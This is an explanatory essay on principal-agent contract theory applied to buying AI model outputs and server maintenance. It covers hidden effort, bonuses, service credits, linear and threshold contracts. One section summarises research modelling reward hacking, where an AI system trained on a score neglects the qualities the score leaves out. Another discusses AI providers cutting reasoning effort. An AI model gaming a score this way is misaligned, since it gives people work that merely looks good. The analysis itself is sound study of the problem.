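# Incentive contracts for outsourced AI and infrastructure services: aligning the client's and the provider's interests

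## Why a client and its provider want different things

An incentive contract ties the price of a service to how well the service turns out. Firms use such contracts when they outsource work that they cannot watch being done. The *client* pays for the service and sets or negotiates the terms. The *provider* delivers the service and bears the cost of doing it well. Economists call the two the principal and the agent, and study their relationship in contract theory, the field for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics. Standard examples are a landlord and a sharecropper, a patient and a doctor, and shareholders and the managers of their company. A business that pays for an AI model's answers, or pays a contractor to run its servers, is in much the same position as the landlord.

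### Two clients who cannot look inside

Suppose a law firm buys summaries of long documents from a company that runs AI models. For each summary, the company chooses a language model and how much computing to use, which it can measure in tokens, the word fragments that the model generates one by one. The law firm sees neither choice. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study this kind of purchase in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. They assume that accuracy increases with the number of tokens but rises more slowly as it nears a ceiling, while each token costs the provider the same amount. The buyer gets the extra accuracy and the provider pays for the extra tokens, so the provider would like to stop sooner than the buyer would.

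Suppose a contractor maintains the servers that run a retailer's website. Good work means testing the backup generators, replacing worn batteries, staffing the night shift and following the checklist when anyone changes a setting. The retailer sees only whether the website is up. In most months it would stay up even if the contractor skipped a generator test, and the contractor would save a technician's wages. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) gives an example of the same problem in power grids, where an operator pays a firm to help keep the grid's frequency steady but cannot inspect the firm's effort and has only a noisy record of the system's output.

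A provider that puts in less effort keeps all of the savings, and under a flat monthly fee it bears none of the resulting harm, at least until the client decides whether to renew. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that a price per token gives an AI provider a reason to be wordy, while a subscription gives it a reason to settle for lower quality to save on costs. Similarly, a server contractor paid by the hour would have a reason to find more hours of work.

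These problems can arise even when neither side acts in bad faith. They require two conditions, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) sets out in its account of the Nobel prize: the parties' interests conflict, and measurement is imperfect. A contractor that cared about the retailer's sales as much as its own profits would need no incentive, and a retailer that could watch every generator test could pay for the tests directly.

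### Why a poor result does not prove poor effort

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, explained why judging the provider on results does not solve this problem. In the cases that interest economists, the client cannot observe the provider's action, and the action affects the outcome without completely determining it. If effort alone determined the outcome, the client could infer the effort from the outcome, but chance also plays a part.

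Data-centre outages can result from chance as well as from poor work by the operator. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports surveys by the Uptime Institute, which tracks data-centre failures. In one survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least a little to their latest serious outage, most commonly because staff had not followed procedures. These errors don't prove that the operator was careless, because careful people make mistakes too. Faults in external fibre and cables, which are usually beyond an operator's control, were the most common cause of publicly reported outages in 2025. Even inside the building, causes are hard to separate. A generator may fail to start because somebody botched its maintenance, but the records will usually list the failure as a power problem.

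The quality of AI services is just as hard to judge. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep replies short. The company wrote that at first it had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Finding the bug alone took more than a week, even with full access to the company's own systems, which a client does not have.

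Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen count the first of those changes as early evidence that AI providers economise on effort, since less reasoning per task means more profit. Anthropic said it made the change because of long delays. It told users through a notice in the product and reversed the change about a month later. Both accounts could be true, because less reasoning shortens the wait and also costs less. Either way, the change is a poor example of hidden effort, since users could see the setting and raise it. When answers worsened in August and September 2025, the cause was three separate infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ (2025). In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added that it never lowers quality on purpose in response to demand. Clients could not have confirmed or refuted that by reading the worsened answers.

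### A month of service in numbers

In the example used throughout, a client buys a month of service that turns out either good, worth 100 to the client, or bad, worth 0. The provider chooses between high and low effort, and the client cannot see which. If they sign no contract, both get 0. Both are risk neutral, meaning that each cares only about how much money it can expect on average.

| Provider's effort | Cost to the provider | Chance of a good month | Expected value to the client, before payment | Total payoff |
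|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 90 − 30 = 60 |
| Low | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

The last column omits the price because the client's payment to the provider cancels out when the two sides are added together. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe a pie whose size depends on the provider's choice of action. The contract both influences that choice and divides the pie. Here the larger pie is 60 and requires high effort.

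A flat fee will not get the provider to put in high effort. Suppose the client pays 40 a month whatever the results. With high effort, the provider nets 10 and the client nets 50. With low effort, the provider nets 30 and the client nets 10. Easing off therefore gains the provider 20 but loses the client 40, so their combined profit falls by 20.

With the same numbers, one bad month is evidence of low effort but not proof. A bad month has a probability of 0.1 under high effort and 0.5 under low effort. A client who initially thought the two effort levels equally likely should now put the probability of low effort at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or five in six. In the remaining one case in six, the client would be blaming a provider that had made a high effort. Over a year of consistently high effort, with each month's luck independent, the chance of at least one bad month is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, about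 72%. A provider that never tries hard still has a good month half the time. Any payment based on results will therefore sometimes reward a provider for luck or penalize it despite high effort.

### The terms of the problem

*Hidden effort* is the provider's choice of care, staff or model that the client cannot observe and so cannot pay for directly. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, a term from insurance, where full cover against fire makes the owner less careful. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* widens the definition to include actions that a court could not verify. For example, a retailer may hear from a former technician that nobody tested the generators and still have no way to make the bill depend on whether they were tested.

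The *outcome* is the measured result, such as uptime or a quality score, and it depends on the provider's effort and on chance. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) often writes it as $x = e + \varepsilon$, where $e$ is effort and $\varepsilon$ is everything the provider does not control, including measurement error. The *first best* is the effort and total payoff that the parties would reach if the client could see effort and write it into the contract. In the example, the first best is high effort and a total payoff of 60.

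Two conditions limit what a contract can achieve without that sight. Write $s(x)$ for the payment that follows outcome $x$, $c(e)$ for the cost of effort $e$, and $E[\,\cdot \mid e\,]$ for the average when the provider chooses $e$. For a provider that gets 0 without a contract and does not mind risk, the conditions are

$$E[s(x) \mid e] - c(e) \ge 0$$

$$E[s(x) \mid e] - c(e) \ge E[s(x) \mid e'] - c(e') \quad \text{for every other effort } e'.$$

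The first condition is the provider's *participation constraint*, which requires the provider to expect at least as much from the contract as from refusing it. The client has one too, since it will not sign if it expects to pay more than the service is worth. The second condition is the *incentive constraint*, which requires the level of effort the client wants to be the most profitable one for the provider. The flat fee of 40 satisfies the first condition at high effort but fails the second.

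*Limited liability* sets a minimum on what the provider receives, however bad the outcome, and so caps penalties. Dütting and colleagues set this minimum at zero, so a client may pay nothing for a bad month but may not collect money from the provider. *Rent* is what the provider earns above the minimum needed for it to accept the contract.

A *service level agreement* is the part of a service contract that sets performance targets and the remedies for missing them. A target of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. One remedy is a *service credit*, a reduction of the client's bill when the provider misses the target. A credit can reduce the bill to zero but not below, so a contract with no other remedy has built-in limited liability. The credit may also be far smaller than the harm. In another survey that Donnellan and colleagues report, 57% of respondents put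 the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. A full refund of a $5,000 monthly bill would cover less than 5% of such a loss.

### What the provider does and what the provider knows

The provider may also know something about its costs or skill that the client does not. Arrow called this hidden information, to distinguish it from hidden action, such as hidden effort. In the example, the client might not know whether high effort costs the provider 30 or 50. At 50, high effort would yield a total of only 40, no better than low effort, so the client would have no reason to pay extra for it. A provider whose true cost was 30 could gain by claiming a higher cost and charging accordingly.

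Holmström encountered the problem in his first job, as a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He collected data from its factories for a model that would help headquarters decide where to invest, and found that the managers wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory the money. Even a hardworking manager would have had a reason to skew the figures.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses timing to distinguish hidden information about the provider's type, which is a problem before the parties deal with each other, from hidden action, which is a problem while they do. That is a good rule of thumb, though Arrow also counts what a provider learns on the job as hidden information. For example, a retailer can see that its contractor replaced a battery without knowing whether the battery needed replacing.

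A client usually deals with hidden information by offering several contracts and learning from the one the provider picks, and with hidden effort by making payment depend on results. Real purchases often involve both problems, and a provider's costs are seldom public. But Sreenivas and Larson can treat costs as known because their provider runs publicly available models. What follows is mainly about hidden effort and treats costs and skill as known to both sides, except where the evidence concerns a client that does not know them.

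### Kinds of evidence

Theory can prove what a contract will lead to if both parties calculate correctly and the model omits nothing important. The second condition is less likely to hold. For example, Arrow considered the relationship between physician and patient an almost perfect instance of the theory, but observed that physicians' fees in practice do not depend on whether the patient recovers.

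To put realistic numbers into the theory, Sreenivas and Larson fitted their accuracy curves to data from six pairs of openly available AI models on two sets of test questions. They then had learning algorithms play the buyer and the provider. The accuracy and token counts are real, but the buyer and provider are simulated, so the results have no consequences for an actual company.

Controlled experiments put people in the two roles and vary the terms, so that a difference in effort can be traced to the contract, but they usually involve small sums and last a short time. Records of contracts in use involve real money, but firms choose their contracts, and the providers that agree to a bonus may be those that already expect to do well. Outside audits of an AI service can detect that a provider delivers something other than what it sold, such as a cheaper model, though they rarely show why.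 Court cases produce internal documents and sworn testimony about what each party did and knew, in far more detail than surveys do, but only for contracts that went badly enough for somebody to sue.

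## What a contract must do when effort is hidden

The flat fee of 40 failed because the provider collected it in good months and bad months alike. Suppose instead that the client pays nothing for a bad month and a bonus $B$ for a good one. High effort then earns the provider $0.9B - 30$ on average, and low effort earns it $0.5B - 10$. The provider chooses high effort if

$$0.9B - 30 \ge 0.5B - 10.$$

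The inequality reduces to $0.4B \ge 20$, so the bonus must be at least 50. At exactly 50, the provider expects 15 whichever effort level it chooses. Economists usually assume that an indifferent provider does what the client prefers, since raising the bonus by a penny would make the provider prefer it too.

### The cheapest contract that works

If the provider cannot receive less than zero, the client's best contract is a bonus of 50 with no fixed fee. A fixed fee would cost the client money without changing the provider's effort, because the provider would get it either way. The bonus costs 45 on average, which leaves the client 45 of the 90 that high effort is worth. The client could instead accept low effort and pay a flat 10, but that would leave it only 40.

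The provider earns a rent of 15 because it could make that much even with low effort. It would still collect the bonus half the time, for an average of 25 against costs of 10. To get high effort, the client has to make it at least as profitable for the provider as low effort.

The total is still 60, so hidden effort has only moved money from the client to the provider. With slightly different numbers, it would reduce the total. If high effort cost 33, the bonus would have to be 57.5, and the client would keep 38.25. The client would do better to settle for low effort and keep 40. The total would then be 40, instead of the 57 that high effort would produce.

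Now suppose the provider can pay the client in bad months. The client still pays a bonus of 50 for a good month but charges the provider a fixed 15 every month. The provider receives 35 for a good month and pays 15 for a bad one. This averages 30, which just covers its costs, so the client gets the whole surplus of 60. Because the provider owes the charge whatever happens, the charge changes how the two sides divide the surplus without affecting the provider's effort, which depends on the bonus.

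### Bonuses, penalties and refunds

A client can write each of these contracts as a bonus or as a penalty. A fee of 50 with a penalty of 50 for a bad month results in the same payments as no fee and a bonus of 50 for a good month.

| Contract | Payment for a good month | Payment for a bad month | Provider expects, after costs | Client expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, bonus of 50 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
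| Fee of 50, penalty of 50 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Charge of 15, bonus of 50 | 35 | −15 | 0 | 60 |
| Fee of 35, penalty of 50 | 35 | −15 | 0 | 60 |

In theory, the provider's effort depends only on the gap between the two payments. For high effort to be worthwhile, the gap must be at least the extra cost of high effort divided by the extra chance of a good month, which here is $20 / 0.4 = 50$.

This standard is hard for service credits to meet. If the client pays a fee of 35 and gets all of it back after a bad month, the gap between the provider's pay in good and bad months is only 35, short of the 50 required. The provider would earn 1.5 from high effort and 7.5 from low effort, so it would choose low effort. A 10% credit would be far weaker. The monthly bill would have to reach 500 for the credit to be worth 50, but a good month is worth only 100 to the client.

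### The general problem

With more levels of effort and more possible outcomes, the client can proceed in two steps, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1983. For each level of effort, it finds the cheapest contract that makes that effort the provider's best choice. It then compares the results and picks the effort that leaves it the most. Number the efforts $i$ and the outcomes $j$, and write $q_{ij}$ for the chance of outcome $j$ under effort $i$, $c_i$ for the cost of the effort and $t_j$ for the payment. If the provider is risk neutral and payments cannot fall below zero, the first step is

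$$\min_{t \ge 0} \sum_j q_{ij} t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_{ij} t_j - c_i \ge \sum_j q_{i'j} t_j - c_{i'} \ \text{ for every other effort } i'.$$

A computer can solve this problem quickly, as Dütting and colleagues explain, because everything in it is linear in the payments. They also give the condition under which no contract can get the provider to choose a particular effort: the provider can produce the same odds of every outcome at lower cost, through another effort or a random mix of efforts. For example, payments for results cannot get a provider to test its generators if the tests never change anything the client measures.

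Holmström's version of 1979 has a provider that dislikes risk. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, derives its central condition. For two efforts and a risk-neutral client, the payment $w(x)$ for outcome $x$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right).$$

Here $u'$ is the value to the provider of one more unit of money. This value falls as the provider gets richer, so the left side rises with the payment. $f_H(x)$ and $f_L(x)$ are the chances of outcome $x$ under high and low effort. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ reflect how tightly the participation and incentive constraints bind. If the client could see effort, $\mu$ would be zero and the payment would be the same for every outcome. When effort is hidden, $\mu$ is positive, and the client pays more for outcomes that are more likely under high effort relative to low effort.

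The best contract pays according to how strongly a result indicates high effort, which may not match the result's value. In an example from Stole, the worst, middle and best outcomes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. The middle outcome is four times as likely under low effort, which makes it stronger evidence of low effort than the worst outcome, so the best contract pays less for it. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with six outcomes in which the best contract pays about 3.93 for a result worth 5 and nothing for a result worth 5.2. A real provider would respond to such a contract by spoiling its best results, so a sensible client would insist that better results never pay less.

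In these models, the client can infer that the provider worked hard, because the contract makes high effort profitable. It can therefore attribute a bad month to bad luck, but it still has to withhold the bonus. A provider that expected to get the bonus anyway would have no reason to make that effort.

### Which signals belong in the contract

Clients can often observe more than the outcome, such as maintenance logs, spot checks or results from similar sites. In 1979, Holmström and Steven Shavell each found the rule for using these signals, called the *informativeness principle*. When the provider is risk-averse, adding a signal to the contract can make both sides better off if and only if it provides evidence about effort beyond what the outcome provides, since any other signal only adds risk.

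Even weak evidence of effort can greatly reduce what the client pays. In the running example, suppose the client also makes a spot check, which the provider passes 80% of the time under high effort and 60% under low effort, whatever the month's outcome. The client pays only if the month is good and the provider passes. The chance of payment is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ under high effort and $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ under low effort, so the bonus must be $20 / 0.42$, or about 47.6. The client's average payment drops from 45 to 34.3, and the provider's rent from 15 to 4.3. A check that a provider passes 60% of the time under low effort would prove little in a dispute, but it saves the client almost 11 a month on average, minus the cost of checking.

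The principle holds less generally for a risk-neutral provider whose pay cannot fall below zero. In the running example, a signal saves the client money only if it reveals some result that is stronger evidence of high effort than a good month is. Investigating the causes of bad months may not save money, because the client already pays nothing for those months.

When the provider dislikes risk, an outage traced to an outside cable should be treated more leniently than one traced to a skipped checklist, because a cable fault is weak evidence of low effort. Stole shows that a provider's pay should also depend on other providers' results unless its luck is independent of theirs. If two contractors maintain sites on one power grid and both sites fail on the same night, the grid is a more likely cause than low effort. The same principle explains insurance deductibles. If carelessness makes accidents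 more likely but doesn't affect their size, the insured person should bear a fixed amount per accident, however large the loss.

### Making the provider the owner

A risk-neutral provider will choose the first best if it receives the full value of the result. In the example, the client would pay the provider the full 100 for every good month and charge it a fixed fee of 60 a month. High effort would earn the provider $90 - 30 - 60 = 0$, and low effort would lose it 20. Because the provider bears all the costs and receives all the benefits of its decisions, it chooses what is best for the two sides combined. This works with any number of effort levels, whereas the bonus of 50 is enough only because the example has two.

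Few clients buy services this way. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen note that a salesperson doesn't usually buy the company. After a bad month, the provider would have spent 30 on the work, paid 60 to the client and received nothing, and many contractors could not survive a run of such months. The client also needs to know the provider's costs to set the price, and may be unable to transfer what it cares about, such as its customers' goodwill. Once it has sold the whole result, the client no longer gains from doing its own part well.

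Models of hidden effort therefore need an assumption that rules out a sale. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) uses a floor on payments, as the running example does. Models in the older tradition assume instead that the provider dislikes risk.

### The price of risk

Suppose the outcome is $x = e + \varepsilon$, effort plus luck, and the contract is linear: the client pays a fixed fee $F$ plus a share $\beta$ of the outcome. The other symbols are

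- $\sigma^2$, the variance of the luck $\varepsilon$, which is normally distributed with mean zero
- $c$, how steeply the cost of effort rises, with effort $e$ costing $\tfrac{1}{2}ce^2$
- $r$, the provider's dislike of risk: it would give up $r/2$ to remove one unit of variance from its pay.

The provider's pay has variance $\beta^2\sigma^2$, so the contract is worth

$$F + \beta e - \tfrac{1}{2}ce^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}r\beta^2\sigma^2$$

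to it. It raises its effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives $e = \beta/c$. The client can adjust $F$ until the provider is just willing to sign, so it chooses the share that makes the total payoff largest:

$$\max_\beta \ \frac{\beta}{c} - \frac{\beta^2}{2c} - \frac{r\beta^2\sigma^2}{2} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \beta = \frac{1}{1 + rc\sigma^2}.$$

With $r = 2$, $c = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the best share is $1/(1 + 1) = 1/2$. The table compares it with a flat fee and with full ownership.

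| Share $\beta$ | Effort | Output minus cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Full ownership leads the provider to choose the first-best effort, but the provider dislikes the risk so much that no surplus is left to share. The best linear contract achieves a total surplus of 1/4, half the first-best total of 1/2.

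The share falls if the provider is more averse to risk or if luck plays a larger part. It also falls if the cost of effort rises more steeply, because effort then responds less to money. Better measurement raises the share. In an application of the informativeness principle, the client can use a second signal, whose correlation with the luck is $\rho$, to cancel part of the noise. The variance in the formula then becomes $\sigma^2(1 - \rho^2)$. With a correlation of 0.7, the best share in the example rises from 50% to about 66%.

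The formula gives the best share among linear contracts. In 1987, Holmström and Paul Milgrom described conditions under which no other contract does better. The provider must adjust its effort continuously as it sees results, and its attitude to risk must not depend on how much it has already earned. A contractor on a year-long contract roughly meets these conditions. Stole notes that if a provider has to choose all its effort at the start, fixed pay with a ruinous penalty for extremely bad results could come close to the first best, provided the client can impose it.

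The client must also be able to commit to not renegotiating the contract. Once the provider has done the work, but before anyone knows the result, its exposure to risk no longer serves a purpose, and both sides would gain from replacing its share with a fixed sum. But a provider that expects this swap won't put in the effort in the first place.

### Measured and unmeasured work

The models so far include only one kind of effort, but a company that summarizes documents can put effort into speed, which the client can measure, or into accuracy, which the client may rarely check. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for measured work can draw effort away from other work.

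Stole gives the general formula. Suppose one unit of effort is worth $v_1$ on the measured task and $v_2$ on the unmeasured one, and $k$ is the amount by which a unit of work on one task raises the cost of the next unit on the other. If each task's own cost rises as in the previous example with $c = 1$, the best share of the measured result is

$$\beta = \frac{v_1 - kv_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1 - k^2)}.$$

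With $r = 2$, $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and both tasks worth 1 per unit, the formula gives these shares:

| How the tasks interact | $k$ | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| Work on one makes the other easier | −0.5 | 0.86 |
| No interaction | 0 | 0.50 |
| Work on one makes the other harder | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Every hour on one is an hour lost to the other | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the best incentive is zero, even though the client can measure speed as well as before. If accuracy were worth three times as much as speed, the numerator would already be negative at $k = 0.5$, and the client would want to charge the provider for being fast. The provider could avoid the charge by slowing down, so the practical answer is again a flat fee.

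These results assume that the provider does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, out of habit or professional pride. If it does not, a flat fee gets the client neither speed nor accuracy. The argument for weak incentives therefore applies better to an established contractor with its own standards than to a supplier that does as little as it can.

Two papers from 2026 apply the model to AI. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an AI system that developers train or select on a score. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. In their model, the system divides a fixed budget of effort among many qualities, of which the score covers only some. If quality $i$ is worth $w_i$ to the designer and has weight $r_i$ in the score, the system acts as if its weight were

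$$\lambda r_i + (1 - \lambda)w_i \ \text{ if the score covers it,} \qquad (1 - \lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not,}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the part of its behaviour that the score drives. Suppose two qualities are each worth 1, the score covers only the first, with weight 1, and $\lambda$ is one half. The system's weights are then 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, it puts 80% of its effort into the first quality, where the designer would want an even split.

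Wang and Huang prove that such a system neglects the unmeasured qualities whatever the training method, as long as the score has some influence and omits at least one quality. They also argue that the problem worsens as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If every pair interacts, a system with 10 tools has at least 55 qualities to check, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. An evaluation team that adds five checks per tool would cover about 91% of the 55 qualities and 10% of the 5,050.

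Wang and Huang's conclusion that distortion must therefore keep growing is less secure. In their model, a score that covers nothing does no harm, because every weight shrinks by the same factor and the system still divides its budget as the designer would. The damage depends on how strongly the score rewards the measured qualities, which low coverage alone doesn't determine. The model also fixes the budget, so it leaves out the provider's incentive to spend less in total, for example by generating fewer tokens. Wang and Huang propose experiments to test their predictions but have not yet run them.

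Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how much each question in an AI benchmark should count if laboratories will work to raise the score. For a single question worth $w$ to society, they derive a weight of $w/(1 + rc\sigma^2)$ in the notation above, which is the formula for the best share multiplied by the question's value. They also estimated stand-ins for value, cost and noise on a standard set of test questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to raise the score on about half the questions. More of the initial training on large amounts of text was the cheapest way on only 14%. A plain average of all the questions would therefore push laboratories towards fine-tuning, whether or not that is what users need. The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters and the noise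 estimates from models with 410 million, so the percentages may well differ for the much larger models that clients buy. A client that pays by a quality score still faces the same choice of weights.

### When the client does not know every option

The calculations above require the client to know everything the provider could do. Carroll (2015) drops that requirement in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*. The client knows some of the provider's options but suspects there are others, and it can't put probabilities on them. It judges each contract by the worst average payoff the contract could give the client.

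Paying the provider a share of the result guarantees the client a minimum even when the client doesn't know all the provider's options. Suppose the provider gets one third of the output and has a known option that would earn it 400 after costs. It will choose that option or one that earns it at least as much, so the client will pay it at least 400. The client keeps the other two thirds of the output, which is twice what it pays, so it gets at least 800. Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees more than the best linear one, which in this model has no fixed fee.

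The reason is that the client knows for certain only the least that the provider will accept. To turn this into a guarantee for itself, it needs a fixed relationship between the provider's payoff and its own. Suppose the monthly outcome could also be mediocre, worth 50, and the client paid 50 for anything that wasn't bad. A free shortcut that produced a mediocre month 30% of the time would earn the provider 15, as much as honest work does, and leave the client with nothing. Under a 50% share, the client would keep half of what any shortcut produced.

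If the known option costs $C$ and produces $V$ on average, the best share is $\sqrt{C/V}$ and the guarantee is $(\sqrt{V} - \sqrt{C})^2$. The client picks whichever known option gives the largest guarantee. In the running example that is high effort, with $C = 30$ and $V = 90$, so the share is about 58% and the guarantee about 16.1. The earlier bonus of 50, which is a 50% share, guarantees 15. But if the provider has no hidden options, the client keeps about 38 with the higher share and 45 with the 50% share. It would then give up about 7 a month to raise its worst case by about 1, which only a very pessimistic client would do.

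Carroll's proof that linear contracts are best requires limited liability, because without it the client could sell the output for 60 and be sure of the full known surplus. The proof would also fail if the client knew that the provider's unknown options all resembled the known ones. The model doesn't cover a provider that can take the output for itself. Linear contracts are still best if the client knows a minimum cost for each average level of output, so the result doesn't depend on the implausible idea that a provider might produce good work for free.

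Linear contracts also emerge when the client is uncertain about other things. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) recounts that Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro asked in 1978 which contract secures the largest fraction of the first best when costs are uncertain, and arrived at linear sharing. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen assume that the client knows the cost and average result of every effort but not how results vary around the average. A linear contract is again the best protection, because its average payment depends only on the average result. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends this to several tasks, each with its own share.

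A client that knows how likely each outcome is at each level of effort may earn much less from a linear contract than from the best possible one. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, whose linear contracts include no fixed fee or charge, find that the best contract can earn the client up to $n$ times as much as the best linear one, where $n$ is the number of effort levels available. With two levels, the best linear contract therefore always earns at least half as much as the best contract.

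The strongest challenge to Carroll's result is that it considers only a single, predictable contract. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever the best linear contract has a positive share, the client can guarantee itself more by choosing at random between linear contracts with different shares. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gain can be arbitrarily large. The provider still gets a linear contract, so the argument for sharing results holds, but Carroll's formula for the share does not. Randomizing helps only if the provider's options are already fixed when the client draws the contract. If the provider can look for new shortcuts after seeing its share, the client faces Carroll's original problem again.

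Carroll also warns economists against citing the theorem to justify the common shortcut of assuming that the client knows all the options and then considering only linear contracts. The best share for a client who knows all the options generally differs from the share that protects a client who doesn't, as the 50% and 58% in the running example show.

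## How penalty and bonus thresholds change the provider's choices

Service level agreements usually set a target and make the payment jump when the outcome crosses it, rather than paying the provider a constant share of the result. This is called a *threshold contract*. In the running example, a month could only be good or bad, so the client had no choice about where to put the jump. With a finer measure, such as uptime or a quality score, the client has to choose both the target and the size of the jump.

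### One prize for clearing a bar

Suppose the client can pay at most $M$ for results, perhaps because its budget is fixed or because the contract can only refund a bill. Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, work out how best to spend that sum. Both sides in their model are risk neutral. The provider either works or shirks for the whole period, and output follows a normal distribution with a higher average if the provider works. The client may attach any payment between 0 and $M$ to any result.

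The best contract pays the whole of $M$ for results above a threshold and nothing for results below it. A client with any other contract, such as one that pays half of $M$ for a middling result and all of it for a good one, can switch to an all-or-nothing prize and set the threshold so that a provider that works expects the same pay. The switch moves money from lower results to higher ones. Higher results are relatively more likely after work than after shirking, so a provider that shirks now expects less. The client therefore gets a stronger incentive for the same expected pay. The argument fails if a better result can be weaker evidence of effort, as in Stole's example with three outcomes.

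Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, used a different ceiling, under which the provider's pay cannot exceed the value of the result. The best contract again has a threshold, with the provider receiving nothing below it and the entire result above it. But this gives the client a reason to spoil good work. With a threshold of 60, the client keeps 59 from a result of 59 and nothing from a result of 61. If a better result must never leave the client worse off, the best contract works like a debt, in which the client takes everything up to a fixed amount and the provider keeps the rest.

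According to *The form of incentive contracts* (2012), the best contract under a ceiling of this kind is debt if incentives for effort achieve more when luck is good, and a capped bonus if they achieve more when luck is bad. Server maintenance is probably closer to the second case, since a tested generator matters only when the mains power fails.

### Measuring the strength of a threshold

Cetemen and colleagues measure how well a bar separates work from shirking with

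$$\Delta = \Phi(z) - \Phi(z - \sqrt{h}), \qquad z = \frac{h - b}{\sqrt{h}}.$$

The symbols are

- $h$, the length of the period. Work raises average output from 0 to $h$, and luck has variance $h$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{h}$
- $b$, the bar, which is the output the provider needs for the prize
- $z$, the distance from the bar up to the average output of a provider that works, in standard deviations. A higher $z$ means an easier bar
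- $\Phi$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. $\Phi(z)$ is the chance of clearing the bar with work, and $\Phi(z - \sqrt{h})$ is the chance without it.

$\Delta$ is how much working raises the provider's chance of winning the prize. The provider works if $M\Delta$ is at least the cost of its effort.

Let $h = 4$, so that luck has a standard deviation of 2, and let effort cost 20. If each unit of output is worth 10 to the client, work adds 40 to the value of the service and costs 20, as high effort does in the running example. The table shows the smallest prize that gets the provider to work.

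| Bar | Output needed | Chance with work | Chance without work | Prize needed | Average payment | Provider's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 3$ | −2 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 127 | 127.0 | 107.0 |
| $z = 2$ | 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 41.9 | 41.0 | 21.0 |
| $z = 1$ | 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 29.3 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| $z = 0$ | 4 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 41.9 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| $z = -1$ | 6 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 127 | 20.2 | 0.2 |

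The incentive is strongest at $z = \sqrt{h}/2$, which is 1 here. This puts the bar halfway between the average output with work and without it. If the client moves the bar two standard deviations in either direction, the prize has to more than quadruple to keep the same incentive, because a provider would usually collect the prize without working if the bar were that low and usually miss it despite working if the bar were that high.

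A harder threshold can cost the client less on average than the one with the smallest prize. At the very hard threshold, the client pays 127 about one time in six, so getting the provider to work costs it 20.2 on average, barely more than the effort itself. At the very easy threshold, it pays the same 127 almost every time. If the client's payment limit is 41.9, both $z = 0$ and $z = 2$ get the provider to work, and the client should choose the harder one. If the limit is below 29.3, no contract based on this output will get the provider to work, because no other payment scheme within the limit gives a stronger incentive than a threshold. As the limit rises, the client can keep raising the threshold and the prize together, and its profit approaches the full surplus of 20.

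That last strategy suits few providers, because at the strictest threshold in the table, a provider that does everything right still goes unpaid five times out of six. A provider with wages to pay would want a premium for taking that risk, or would refuse it.

### Mirrlees's rare and terrible penalty

The counterpart of a huge prize for a rare success is a huge penalty for a rare failure. James Mirrlees worked out the penalty version in the 1970s for a provider that dislikes risk, and Holmström introduces the idea with a simpler case. Suppose the result is the provider's effort plus luck, and luck is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A client that wants an effort of 5 pays a fixed fee for any result of at least 5 and imposes a severe penalty for anything lower. A result of 4.9 proves that the provider's effort was below 5. A provider that makes the full effort is certain to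 avoid the penalty, so it bears no risk.

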